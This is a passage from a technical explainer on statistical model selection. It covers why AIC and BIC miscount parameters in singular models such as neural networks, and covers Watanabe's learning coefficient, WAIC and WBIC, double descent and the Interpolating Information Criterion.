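Zens and Steel also tried a shortcut, which made more difference than the choice of formula. They estimated the hidden scores once, from a model with no predictors, and reused them for every candidate. At 50,000 observations, this cut the average time to score all 1,024 models from 742 seconds to 14. The average Brier score rose to 0.0227 with the new criterion and 0.0312 with free energy, although all the methods approached perfect accuracy as the sample grew. The shortcut favours smaller models because it pulls the coefficients towards zero.

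That bias appeared in survey data on whether 41,587 people in 35 African countries intended to migrate, with 74 candidate predictors. The full method took more than two days and the shortcut took two hours. Their best models differed on seven predictors, all of which the full method included and the shortcut left out. On counts of migration between Austrian districts, where each observation carried much more information, the best models differed on only two of 43 predictors.

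## Why does counting parameters go wrong when parameters are redundant?

AIC and BIC assume that each parameter changes the model's distribution in a way that no other parameter can. In a neural network, many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so the parameter count $k$ overstates the model's flexibility. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory replaces $k/2$ in the Bayes free energy with a number that depends on how much of the prior lies close to the truth. That number can be far smaller than $k/2$.

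### Different weights, same function

In a network with one hidden layer, each hidden unit computes a weighted sum of the inputs, applies a fixed nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by an outgoing weight. The network's output is the sum of these products.

Swapping two hidden units in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves a network's output unchanged. Reversing the sign of all of a unit's weights also leaves it unchanged if the nonlinear function is tanh. A network with one hidden layer of ten tanh units therefore has $10!\times2^{10}$, or about 3.7 billion, copies of almost every setting of its weights. These copies are separate points, and the log-likelihood can have an ordinary quadratic peak at each. Applying Laplace's method at only one peak leaves out the others, which makes the free energy about 22 nats too high if the prior treats the copies alike. This error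 is large, but it does not grow with the amount of data.

Rescaling creates a worse kind of redundancy. A ReLU unit outputs zero for a negative sum and passes a positive sum through unchanged, so doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing weight doesn't change the network's output. The same holds for any positive factor, so the equivalent settings form a continuous curve along which the likelihood is flat. The Fisher information matrix therefore loses rank and has no inverse, which the derivations of AIC and BIC both need. This redundancy is simple to remove by fixing the length of each unit's incoming weight vector and counting only the parameters that remain.

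No single smaller parameter count corrects for unused units, because the number of redundant directions depends on the weights. If a unit's outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the network's output, as Levine notes for whole layers, but if the outgoing weight is not zero, the incoming weights affect the output.

### A mean written as a product

The smallest example with this behaviour is a variant of M1, the model with a free mean and known variance 1. Write the mean as a product $ab$ and call the result M2. It describes exactly the same distributions as M1, but it has two parameters. Its Fisher information matrix is

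$$J = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & ab\\ ab & a^2\end{pmatrix}$$

The determinant is zero for every $a$ and $b$. The rank is 1 everywhere except at $a=b=0$, where it is 0.

AIC penalizes M2 by 2 nats. But M2's best fit has $\hat a\hat b=\bar y$, which gives the same fitted distribution as M1, so its true optimism is also the same, 1 nat. In the running example, with 100 observations and an average of 0.2, M2's AIC equals M0's, while M1's is 1.00 nats lower. M2's BIC is 2.61 nats above M0's, while M1's is only 0.30 above. Writing the mean as a product changes both comparisons with M0, even though M1 and M2 make the same predictions.

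The Bayes free energy can differ between M1 and M2, but for another reason. Priors on $a$ and $b$ imply a prior on their product. With a standard normal prior on each, the product has mean 0 and variance 1, like M1's prior, but its density rises without limit near zero. M2's exact Bayes free energy is then 0.13 nats below M0's. BIC is off by 2.74 nats and favours M0.

### Volume instead of a count

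BIC's penalty, as derived earlier, is minus the log of the fraction of the prior that the data leave plausible. That idea still works when parameters are redundant if we measure the fraction instead of assuming it shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt n$ for each parameter.

For simplicity, let the prior be uniform on the square where $a$ and $b$ both lie between −1 and 1. With $n$ observations, the data cannot distinguish means that are closer than about $\delta=1/\sqrt n$. If the true product is zero, the plausible settings are those with $|ab|\le\delta$. For a given $a$, this requires $|b|\le\delta/|a|$, which every $b$ satisfies if $|a|\le\delta$. Averaging over $a$ gives the plausible fraction of the square:

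$$\int_0^1\min\!\Big(1,\frac{\delta}{a}\Big)\,da = \delta + \delta\log\frac1\delta = \frac{1}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\tfrac12\log n\Big)$$

The negative log of this is $\tfrac12\log n-\log\log n$, up to a bounded term. The region is a cross along the two axes, and the logarithm comes from its long, thin arms. Levine works through the same case with the loss $a^2b^2$.

If the true product is some other number $c$, the plausible settings form a thin band along the curve $ab=c$. The band's width is proportional to $\delta$, and it covers a fraction of about $\delta\log(1/|c|)$, so the penalty is $\tfrac12\log n$ plus a constant. Two ordinary parameters, each known to within $\delta$, would leave only $\delta^2$, and the penalty would be $\log n$. At a thousand observations the three cases compare as follows:

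| Case, n = 1,000 | Plausible fraction of the prior | Minus its log | Leading terms | Their value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product model, true product 0 | 14% | 1.96 | ½ log n − log log n | 1.52 |
| Product model, true product 0.5 | 2.2% | 3.82 | ½ log n | 3.45 |
| Two ordinary parameters (BIC) | 0.1% | 6.91 | log n | 6.91 |

When the true product is zero, the posterior gradually concentrates near the point where the two axes cross as observations accumulate. The square where $a$ and $b$ are both within 0.1 of zero holds 1% of the prior, but 7% of the plausible region at a thousand observations and 42% at a million. Every point on the axes fits the truth equally well, but points near the crossing are surrounded by more values of $a$ and $b$ that fit almost as well.

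### Watanabe's theorem

The general result follows the same steps. Let $K(\theta)$ be the KL divergence from the true distribution to the model at $\theta$, and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the prior probability that $K(\theta)\le\varepsilon$. For small $\varepsilon$ this volume has the form

$$V(\varepsilon)\approx C\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\Big(\log\frac1\varepsilon\Big)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is a positive rational number called the learning coefficient, or real log canonical threshold. The multiplicity $m$ is a whole number between 1 and $k$. In M2, $K$ is half the squared error in the mean, so an error of $\delta$ corresponds to $\varepsilon=\delta^2/2$. The calculation above therefore gives $\lambda=\tfrac12$ in both cases, with $m=2$ if the true product is zero and $m=1$ otherwise.

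With $n$ observations, the evidence mostly comes from parameters with $K(\theta)$ up to about $1/n$. Putting $\varepsilon=1/n$ into the volume formula suggests Watanabe's theorem:

$$-\log p(y) = -\log p(y\mid\theta^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n + O_p(1)$$

Here $\theta^*$ is any parameter setting that gives the true distribution, and $O_p(1)$ is a random error that stays bounded as $n$ grows. In a regular model, the region with $K\le\varepsilon$ is a small ellipsoid whose axes are proportional to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Its volume is proportional to $\varepsilon^{k/2}$, so $\lambda=k/2$ and $m=1$, and the theorem reduces to BIC.

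The theorem assumes independent data and a model that depends on its parameters through functions with convergent power series. It also limits how much the log-likelihood ratio can vary near the truth. Unlike Laplace's method, it does not require an invertible Fisher matrix. *Variational Bayesian Neural Networks via Resolution of Singularities* (2023) calls Laplace's method "egregiously inappropriate" for neural networks but notes that its use in Bayesian deep learning was growing.

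The learning coefficient also determines the excess prediction loss. If the forecaster averages predictions over the posterior, the expected loss on a new observation exceeds the unavoidable loss by about $\lambda/n$. Over $n$ new observations, the excess is about $\lambda$ nats. For a regular model, this is the half nat per parameter from AIC's derivation. For M2, it is half a nat in total, although the model has two parameters.

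Replacing $k$ with the rank of the Fisher matrix at the true parameters does not repair BIC. In M2, the rank is zero at $a=b=0$, so the complexity penalty would be zero, but the learning coefficient there is still $\tfrac12$. The second-order terms vanish at that point, while the fourth-order term $a^2b^2$ still constrains the parameters.

Depth can push the coefficient much lower. Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, gave the first algorithm that computes the coefficient exactly for any two-parameter model whose divergence is equivalent to a polynomial. They applied it to small networks that reuse the same two parameters in every layer and square the activations between layers. The true function was zero, with both parameters zero:

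| Layers | Learning coefficient | Penalty at n = 1,000, leading term | BIC's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 5.18 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1.73 | 6.91 |
| 3 | 3/28 | 0.74 | 6.91 |
| 4 | 1/20 | 0.35 | 6.91 |
| 5 | 3/124 | 0.17 | 6.91 |

Each squaring makes a small weight's effect on the output even smaller, so a wider range of weights around zero gives outputs indistinguishable from the true function's. These figures apply only at that point, and the same five-layer network could have a much larger coefficient for a different true function.

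Watanabe points out that the theorem's coefficient depends on the unknown distribution of the data as well as on the model and the prior. This is the main obstacle to using the theorem directly, because a researcher cannot look up the coefficient and put it into BIC. Mathias Drton and Martyn Plummer's singular BIC, published in 2017, avoids this problem by combining the coefficients that would apply if each of the smaller candidate models were true. The method requires those coefficients, or bounds on them, which mathematicians have worked out only for certain families of models.

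### WAIC and WBIC

Watanabe's two criteria are computed from posterior samples, without needing the coefficient. *An Asymptotic Equation Linking WAIC and WBIC in Singular Models* (2025) explains that the widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the loss on new data, as AIC does, and the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC) estimates the Bayes free energy, as BIC does.

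On the half scale, WAIC is

$$\mathrm{WAIC} = -\sum_{i=1}^n\log\mathbb{E}_{\theta\mid y}\big[p(y_i\mid\theta)\big] + \sum_{i=1}^n\mathrm{Var}_{\theta\mid y}\big[\log p(y_i\mid\theta)\big]$$

The first sum measures how poorly the posterior-averaged prediction fits the training data. The second measures how much the log probability of each observation varies across the posterior. Moving along a redundant direction changes no probability, so it adds nothing to this variance. In the running example, with a sample variance of 1, the penalty is about 1.00 for M1 and 1.05 for M2, while the AIC penalties are 1 and 2.

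WAIC scores an averaged prediction instead of the best fit. In singular models, Bayesian averaging predicts new data better than the maximum-likelihood estimate does, according to the same 2025 paper.

WBIC is even simpler to state. It is the average misfit over the Gibbs posterior at one particular inverse temperature:

$$\mathrm{WBIC} = \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big],\qquad \beta=\frac{1}{\log n}$$

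This temperature comes from thermodynamic integration, described earlier, which obtains the Bayes free energy by averaging this misfit over all $\beta$ from 0 to 1. The misfit falls steadily as $\beta$ rises, so it equals its average at exactly one temperature, and sampling at that temperature alone would be enough to obtain the free energy. *Investigation of the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2015) describes finding the exact temperature as challenging, but its large-sample value is easy to derive.

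Raising the likelihood to the power $\beta$ has roughly the effect of having $\beta n$ observations instead of $n$. By the volume argument, with $Z_\beta$ again the normalising integral of the Gibbs posterior,

$$-\log Z_\beta \approx -\beta\log p(y\mid\theta^*) + \lambda\log(\beta n)$$

The derivative of the left side with respect to $\beta$ is the average misfit, so

$$\mathbb{E}_\beta\big[-\log p(y\mid\theta)\big] \approx -\log p(y\mid\theta^*) + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

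This equals the leading terms of the Bayes free energy when $\lambda/\beta=\lambda\log n$. The unknown coefficient $\lambda$ cancels, so $\beta=1/\log n$. Watanabe proved that the exact $\beta$ approaches this value, and that WBIC agrees with BIC to leading order in regular models.

With standard normal priors on M1's mean and on M2's two factors, the running example gives:

| Score minus M0's | AIC | BIC | WBIC | Exact Bayes free energy |
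|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, mean μ | −1.00 | +0.30 | +0.21 | +0.33 |
| M2, mean ab | 0.00 | +2.61 | −0.06 | −0.13 |

WBIC is slightly worse than BIC for the regular model and far better for the singular one, but it still has errors. *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) shows that the average WBIC includes $\lambda\log n$ but omits the $\log\log n$ term. Its random error can also grow as $\sqrt{\log n}$. WBIC also requires sampling, which can add error. For the two-parameter networks above, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues compared a common sampling estimate of the coefficient with the exact value and found it 10% too low with one layer and 75% too low with five. They used one fixed configuration of the sampler, so better tuning might reduce the error.

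### What a factorised posterior costs here

Variational free energy does not count parameters, but redundant parameters can still inflate its complexity penalty if $q$ does not cover the flat directions.

Give M2 a $q$ in which $a$ and $b$ are independent normal variables, with standard normal priors, and suppose the data average exactly zero. The best $q$ is centred on zero. If its variances are $s_a$ and $s_b$, the average misfit above the best fit is $\tfrac n2 s_as_b$, and

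$$F(q) = \text{best misfit} + \frac n2 s_as_b + \frac12\big(s_a-1-\log s_a\big)+\frac12\big(s_b-1-\log s_b\big)$$

The minimum is at $s_a=s_b\approx1/\sqrt n$, where the total penalty is about $\tfrac12\log n-\tfrac12$. The coefficient of $\log n$ is right, but the $-\log\log n$ term is missing. The true posterior is shaped like a cross, and this $q$ is round and covers only its centre.

The result is worse if the product is not zero. The posterior is then a ridge along the curve $ab=c$, and an uncorrelated normal distribution can sit at only one point of the ridge. It has to be narrow in both directions, with variances of order $1/n$, so the penalty grows as $\log n$, just as BIC's does. The table gives the penalties in nats above the best fit, for data whose average equals the true product:

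| n | Product 0: exact | Product 0: factorised q | Product 0.5: exact | Product 0.5: factorised q | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.41 | 1.90 | 2.58 | 4.41 | 4.61 |
| 1,000 | 2.24 | 2.99 | 3.76 | 6.71 | 6.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.10 | 6.41 | 7.21 | 13.62 | 13.82 |

The gap between variational and Bayes free energy approaches a constant in regular models, but here it keeps growing, very slowly in the first case and as $\tfrac12\log n$ in the second.

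A change of coordinates removes most of the second gap. If we use $a$ and the product $ab$ as coordinates instead of $a$ and $b$, only the product affects the data, so a factorised $q$ can stay wide in $a$ and have a complexity penalty of only $\tfrac12\log n$. More generally, *Evidence bounds in singular models* (2020) proves that a factorised $q$ recovers the learning coefficient whenever the model is in normal form, meaning coordinates in which the divergence is locally a product of powers of the parameters. Such coordinates always exist under Watanabe's conditions, but finding them means resolving the model's singularities, which is very hard for a network of any substantial size.

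Researchers normally use the original parameters, and for those Watanabe reports that the variational free energy of a singular model has a different coefficient of $\log n$ from the Bayes free energy. Two families show how it differs. Shinichi Nakajima and Sumio Watanabe solved reduced-rank regression in 2007. This is a linear network with $M$ inputs, $N$ outputs and a narrow hidden layer, and so a matrix version of $ab$. With a $q$ that treats the two layers as independent, each hidden unit that the truth needs adds $\tfrac{M+N}{2}\log n$, as under BIC. Each surplus unit adds only half the smaller of $M$ and $N$, times $\log n$. For ten inputs, ten outputs and three hidden units, the coefficients are:

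| Hidden units the truth needs | Bayes free energy | Variational free energy | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 18 | 20 | 30 |
| 3 of 3 | 25.5 | 30 | 30 |

Variational free energy thus recognises most of the redundancy in surplus units, but none of it in the units that are in use.

For mixtures of normal distributions, Kazuho Watanabe and Sumio Watanabe proved in 2006 that the coefficient of $\log n$ depends on the prior for the mixing weights. Suppose this is a Dirichlet prior, the usual choice for proportions, with parameter $\phi$, and the components are in $M$ dimensions with known covariance. If $\phi$ is at most $\tfrac{M+1}{2}$, a surplus component adds no more than $\phi\log n$, because $q$ can empty it. With a larger $\phi$, every component keeps some weight and a surplus one adds $\tfrac{M+1}{2}\log n$, the same as BIC's penalty. With two dimensions and a thousand observations,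 a surplus component adds at most 6.91 nats under a uniform prior on the weights ($\phi=1$), compared with 10.36 under BIC. Changing the prior can therefore change how fast the total grows with $n$, whereas in a regular model it would change the total by only a constant.

### How large the error is in recent tests

Rao (2026), in *Evidence Slopes and Effective Dimension in Singular Linear Models*, measured BIC's error where the exact evidence is available. The model is a linear regression with six coefficients, of which the data can determine only $r$ independent combinations. Its learning coefficient is $r/2$. BIC's score should therefore exceed the Bayes free energy by a gap that grows by $(6-r)/2$ nats for each unit of $\log n$:

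| Rank r | Predicted growth of BIC's excess | Measured growth | Measured growth with r/2 in place of k/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.50 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 1.97 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.49 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | −0.06 |
| 6 | 0.0 | −0.07 | −0.07 |

At rank 1, going from 100 observations to 10,000 would add 11.5 nats to BIC's error. Rao's written formula has the opposite sign, but the measurements and the algebra both show that BIC's penalty is too large. Rao also compared two descriptions of the same three-dimensional subspace, one with three columns and one with six. Their exact log evidences differed by 0.23 nats and their BIC scores by 7.95.

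This is clear confirmation in an easy case. Rao's regression has the same number of redundant directions everywhere, so discarding them would make the model regular. The test has no point like the crossing point of M2.

Low-rank adaptation, the standard low-compute way to fine-tune a large network, has redundant parameters. It freezes a weight matrix and learns an update $BA$, the product of two thin matrices whose inner dimension $r$ is small. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) shows that the coefficient of $\log n$ in the free energy depends on the frozen network as well as on $A$ and $B$, because some changes to the matrix may not affect the output. The paper's smallest example is a rank-one update of a two-by-two matrix, which has four parameters, so $k/2=2$. If all four entries of the matrix affect the output, the coefficient is $\tfrac32$. For the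 particular true update chosen in the paper, it falls to 1 if one off-diagonal entry has no effect.

They then estimated the coefficient for RoBERTa, a language model whose layers are 768 units wide, adapting one matrix at a time with $r=8$. Each adapter has 12,288 parameters. The formula for reduced-rank regression gives 6,112, barely below $k/2=6{,}144$, but every estimate was below 256. With 512 training examples, these estimates would make the leading penalty less than 1,600 nats, compared with about 38,300 for BIC.

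Geometry explains only part of that difference. With 512 examples and one output each, the Fisher matrix computed from the data cannot have a rank above 512, and 256 is half of that. The estimates therefore partly reflect how little data there was, and BIC's large-sample argument would fail with so little data anyway. The comparison between layers is more informative, because their estimates differed strongly even though all the layers had the same number of parameters and examples.

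A simulation in the same paper supports the point about rank made with M2. When the true update had rank 1 and the adapter had rank 8, neither simple count worked: the estimates were far above the value from a quadratic approximation at the true parameters, and below the value from the reduced-rank formula. Ferry and colleagues treat the network's output as linear in the update. In a test on rotated digits, that approximation was good early in fine-tuning, but its error eventually became as large as the change in output.

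### Can BIC still choose the right model?

Zhou, Ng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Differentiable Causal Discovery for Singular Linear Models under Confounding* that BIC's error in estimating the evidence can lead to the wrong choice of model. They simulated a thousand observations from a causal graph of five variables with hidden common causes, and compared the true graph with one missing a single edge. At an ordinary parameter setting, the true graph scored clearly better under BIC. At a singular setting, the smaller graph scored better by 5.73. Judging by the totals, these scores appear to be on the doubled scale, which would make the difference about 2.9 nats. WBIC put the true graph ahead by 0.99 nats, which they describe as essentially a tie.

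At the singular setting, however, both graphs can produce the same distribution, so no score based on the data could recover the missing edge. BIC chose the smaller of two models that both contain the true distribution. This choice gets the causes wrong, but it is the one that consistency requires.

Nguyen and Hirose (2026), in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection in Exploratory Factor Analysis*, prove that BIC gives the correct answer to that question in another singular family. Factor analysis explains the correlations among $p$ measured variables by a smaller number of hidden factors. Surplus factors make the model singular because their loadings can vanish or rotate without changing the distribution. Nguyen and Hirose avoid this difficulty by working with the covariance matrices each model can produce instead of the loadings. The earlier argument for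 BIC's consistency then applies, because surplus factors improve the fit by at most a multiple of $\log\log n$. With ten variables and a thousand observations, a third factor adds eight parameters and increases the penalty by 27.6 nats. With enough data, BIC therefore selects the smallest number of factors that gives the best approximation, even if no candidate is exactly true.

Their proof requires all the best-approximating models to share the same best covariance matrices. Otherwise, the fits of two equally good but different approximations could differ by random amounts of order $\sqrt n$, and a penalty of order $\log n$ would be too small to decide between them. The theorem does not cover AIC, whose extra penalty for those eight parameters is 8 nats at any sample size. It also does not show that BIC approximates the evidence. Nguyen and Hirose treat that as a separate question, which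 still requires the learning coefficient.

Although BIC is consistent, the excess penalty can make it miss a real effect more often in a finite sample. With 100 observations, BIC selects M2 over M0 only if the average is more than $\sqrt{2\log n} = 3.03$ standard errors from zero, compared with 2.15 for M1. If the true mean is 0.2, BIC detects it 44% of the time at this sample size when the mean is parameterized as $\mu$, but 15% of the time when it is parameterized as $ab$.

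## What happens when a network has more parameters than data points?

The derivations of AIC and BIC let the number of data points $n$ grow while the number of parameters $k$ stays fixed. A network with more parameters than data points breaks that assumption even if none of its parameters is redundant. The penalties can then be so large that both criteria rank random guessing above a network that predicts well. Researchers have proposed replacements that use the size of the fitted coefficients and the geometry of the model instead of $k$, but have tested them almost entirely on models that are linear in their parameters.

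### The formulas outside their range

ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, has about 11.2 million parameters. CIFAR-10, a common training set for it, has 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. AIC's penalty is therefore 224 nats per image, and BIC's is 1,212. Guessing uniformly among the ten classes has a loss of $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats per image and needs no parameters. AIC would therefore rank guessing above even a perfect classifier if the classifier had more than about 115,000 parameters. For BIC, the threshold is about 21,000.

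These figures come from applying the formulas outside the range where they hold, so they don't measure how much the network overfits. Linear regression shows how far off the parameter count can be. Suppose the noise has a known variance of 1 and new data arrive at the same inputs as the old. Once $k$ reaches $n$, the regression can reproduce every training value exactly. A new value at the same input differs from the old one by the difference between two independent noise terms, so the average gap between training and test scores is 1 nat per data point, however large $k$ becomes. *Asymptotic Optimism of Random-Design Linear and Kernel Regression Models* (2025) defines the classical degrees of freedom as the trace of the matrix that turns observed values into fitted ones. This trace equals $k$ until $k$ reaches $n$, and then stays at $n$.

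If the regression also estimates the noise variance, the criteria fail in the opposite direction. An exact fit makes the estimated variance zero and the likelihood infinite, so AIC and BIC rank any model that fits exactly above any that doesn't, however large its penalty.

A language model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of training text gets much smaller penalties: 0.05 nats per token from AIC and 0.70 from BIC. With 20 tokens per parameter, it also meets Kass and Raftery's rough guide for Laplace's method. The formulas still don't apply, because the network is singular, neighbouring tokens are not independent, and training stops short of the maximum likelihood. Developers also tend to increase $k$ along with $n$. If training uses each passage only once, the loss on a passage just before the model trains on it is a fair test score and needs no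 correction for optimism.

### Why the error peaks where k equals n

When $k$ exceeds $n$, infinitely many settings of a linear regression's coefficients interpolate the training data, meaning they fit it exactly. The usual choice is the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that gradient descent finds this solution if it starts near zero.

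With one observation and one feature $x$, the fitted coefficient is $y/x$, so a small $x$ magnifies any noise in $y$. The noise contributes a variance proportional to $1/x^2$, which has an infinite average if $x$ has a standard normal distribution. With $k > 2$ independent features of this kind, the squared length of the feature vector replaces $x^2$, and the average becomes $1/(k-2)$. It falls from 1 with three features to 0.125 with ten, because ten features are rarely all close to zero.

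For $n$ observations, independent standard normal features and noise variance 1, the noise adds the following to the average squared error of a new prediction:

$$\frac{k}{n-k-1}\ \text{ if } k<n-1, \qquad \frac{n}{k-n-1}\ \text{ if } k>n+1$$

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Re-examining Double Descent and Scaling Laws under Norm-based Capacity via Deterministic Equivalence*, give general formulas that reduce to nearly the same expressions in large samples. The table shows the resulting loss over 100 new observations when $n=100$, next to the $k/2$ that AIC's derivation allows for it. The last column is the average share of the true signal that the minimum-norm solution misses, $1-n/k$:

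| Parameters | Loss from noise, in nats | AIC's allowance | Signal missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.6 | 5 | 0% |
| 50 | 51.0 | 25 | 0% |
| 90 | 500 | 45 | 0% |
| 98 | 4,900 | 49 | 0% |
| 102 | 5,000 | 51 | 2% |
| 110 | 556 | 55 | 9% |
| 200 | 50.5 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 5.6 | 500 | 90% |

AIC's penalty is far too small near $k=n$ and far too large at $k=1{,}000$. The AICc penalty grows without limit as $k$ approaches $n-1$, but becomes negative beyond that point.

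When test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again, the pattern is called double descent. The second fall doesn't guarantee that a larger model is better. In the table, noise adds little error to the largest model's fit, but the model misses 90% of the signal because every feature is equally strong and the fit spreads over all of them. Peter Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2020 that interpolation can be nearly harmless when the signal lies in a few strong directions and many weak directions absorb the noise.

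### Double descent in experiments

Mikhail Belkin and three colleagues named double descent in 2019. They found it in neural networks, decision trees, boosting (which adds small trees in sequence to correct earlier errors) and linear regression on random features. *A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) cites a 1989 paper on minimum-norm regression as possibly the first demonstration of the effect, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) also dates it to about three decades before 2019.

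Later experiments extended the result to larger networks. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) lists reports for convolutional networks, ResNets and Transformers, including work by Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues. Theory has advanced mostly for linear models. For example, Xu, Shen and Zhao derived exact risk bounds for minimum-norm regression on randomly sampled Fourier features in *Double Descent for Random Fourier Series Models* (2026).

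The peak may matter little in practice. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that suitable regularisation, such as stopping training early, removes the peak. They also note that it generally does not appear in studies of how the loss of language models or vision transformers changes with size. AIC and BIC are no more valid where the peak is missing, since a smooth curve can keep falling well past the point where, based on their penalties, it should rise.

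### Counting the parameters a model uses on new data

Curth and colleagues argue that double descent in the non-neural examples comes from the way Belkin's team added parameters. In the tree experiment, Belkin's team first let a single tree grow more leaves. Once it could grow no further, they added more trees and averaged the predictions. With the number of trees fixed, the test error followed an ordinary U or L shape as the leaves increased. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only reduced the error. The double descent curve joins these two curves end to end. Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it by switching from leaves to trees earlier. The boosting experiment had the same structure.

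The switch is less visible in linear regression. Curth and colleagues prove that minimum-norm regression with $k>n$ features gives the same predictions as ordinary least squares on $n$ combinations of those features, which the method builds without using the labels. Each new feature adds a fitted coefficient until there are $n$, after which the number stays fixed and new features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues produced curves with several peaks by alternating between these two ways of adding features.

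They also propose a count that works for all three methods. Each method is a smoother, meaning that its prediction at an input $x$ is a weighted sum of the training labels, $\hat f(x)=\sum_i s_i(x)\,y_i$. For a set of $n_0$ inputs $x_j$, the effective number of parameters is

$$p_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{n_0}\sum_{j=1}^{n_0}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x_j)^2$$

A method that averages the five nearest of 100 labels gives each of those five a weight of $\tfrac15$, so it uses 20 effective parameters. Ordinary least squares with $k<n$ uses exactly $k$ on its training inputs. An interpolating model uses $n$ on those inputs, because it gives each training point's own label a weight of 1 and every other label a weight of 0. On new inputs, the number of effective parameters can be much lower. In the regression table, this number is twice the loss from noise, so the models with 10 and 1,000 parameters both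 use about 11.

When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective parameter count measured on new inputs, the double descent curves became U-shaped for trees, boosting and random-feature regression. This follows partly from how the count is defined. If the weights don't depend on the labels, the count is proportional to the variance of the predictions, which is the part of the error that peaks. The count leaves out error from signal that the model misses, so it can't rank models by itself. The two regressions with 11 effective parameters have the same error from noise, but the larger one also misses 90% of the signal.

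Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out. In *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024) extended the count to small networks by approximating each training step with its first-order effect on the predictions. With squared loss, this approximation makes the trained network's prediction a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the starting weights. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. As the networks grew, the effective count on training images kept rising, while the count on test images fell once the networks could interpolate.

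The approximation is accurate only for small training steps, and it needs the gradient for every training and test example at every step. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar expect this to be impractical for extremely large networks. There is also little evidence that the count works for choosing models. Curth and colleagues used it to choose settings for boosted trees with zero training error, but they call the evidence anecdotal. The count is attractive because it needs test inputs but no test labels.

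The norm of the coefficients is easier to compute. In the linear and random-feature models that Wang and colleagues studied, plotting test error against the norm removes double descent. Beyond the threshold, the error rises with the norm, almost linearly when regularisation is weak. But when an underparameterised and an overparameterised model have the same norm, the overparameterised one predicts better. Comparing models of different sizes therefore requires a second term in addition to the norm.

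### The Interpolating Information Criterion

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, derive such a score, the IIC, from the evidence. They start by replacing the large model with an equivalent smaller one. The likelihood depends on the parameters only through the model's predictions at the $n$ training inputs, so parameter settings with the same predictions have the same likelihood. Adding up the prior probability of the settings that share each set of predictions gives a prior over the $n$ predictions. A model with these predictions as its parameters has exactly the same evidence as the original.

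As the assumed noise shrinks to zero, only predictions that match the labels keep any likelihood. The evidence then becomes the prior density of the predictions at the observed labels. Laplace's method approximates this density, and choosing the best width for the prior gives, for one output per data point,

$$\mathrm{IIC} = \log\big[R(\hat\theta)-R(\theta_0)\big] + \frac1n\log\det G + \frac1n\log C - \log n$$

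Here $R$ is minus the log of the prior density, up to a constant, $\theta_0$ is the prior's peak, and $\hat\theta$ is the most probable set of parameters that interpolates the data. The first term measures how implausible the parameters must be to fit the labels. Each entry of the $n\times n$ matrix $G$ is the dot product of two predictions' gradients with respect to the parameters. The second term, called sharpness, therefore measures how strongly the predictions respond to small parameter changes. $C$ compares the curvature of $R$ along the set of interpolating parameters with its curvature at $\theta_0$. A lower IIC is better, and multiplying a difference in IIC by $n/2$ converts it to nats of Bayes free energy.

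For linear regression with a normal prior centred on zero, $G$ is $XX^\top$, where the rows of $X$ are the training inputs, and the formula simplifies to

$$\mathrm{IIC} = 2\log\lVert\hat\theta\rVert_2 + \frac1n\log\det XX^\top - \log n$$

The score no longer contains the number of parameters and depends instead on how well the features match the labels. Multiplying every feature by ten leaves it unchanged, because the coefficients shrink by as much as the sharpness term grows. Suppose there are two observations and $XX^\top$ has eigenvalues 4 and 1. The prior over predictions is then twice as wide in the first direction as in the second. Labels of a given size score 1.39 nats lower (better) if they lie in the first direction than if they lie in the second. Extra features lower the score if they shift more of the prior towards the observed labels.

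The derivation requires that the model can interpolate the data, that its predictions vary smoothly with the parameters, that the gradients of the $n$ predictions are linearly independent on the interpolating set, and that there is a unique best interpolating setting. The noise must shrink to zero before the prior narrows, because taking the limits in another order gives a different estimate. Classifiers trained on the usual log loss fall outside the framework, but a squared loss on the class probabilities fits it. For a neural network, the prior is the hardest requirement to meet. The optimiser and the starting weights make some interpolating solutions more likely than others, and nobody knows the $R$ that describes this bias.

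Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the IIC on random Fourier features, which are cosines of random combinations of the inputs. They averaged results over 100 draws of 1,000 examples each from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Beyond the threshold, the IIC and the test error both fell as features were added. The comparison has to leave out the region around $k=n$, where the error is worst.

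### Norm against sharpness in linear models

Hu and Hodgkinson (2026), in *A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, work out the score for other ways of choosing an interpolating solution. In place of the sum of squares, their method minimises the sum of the coefficients' absolute values raised to a power $p$. For $p\ge2$, the score is

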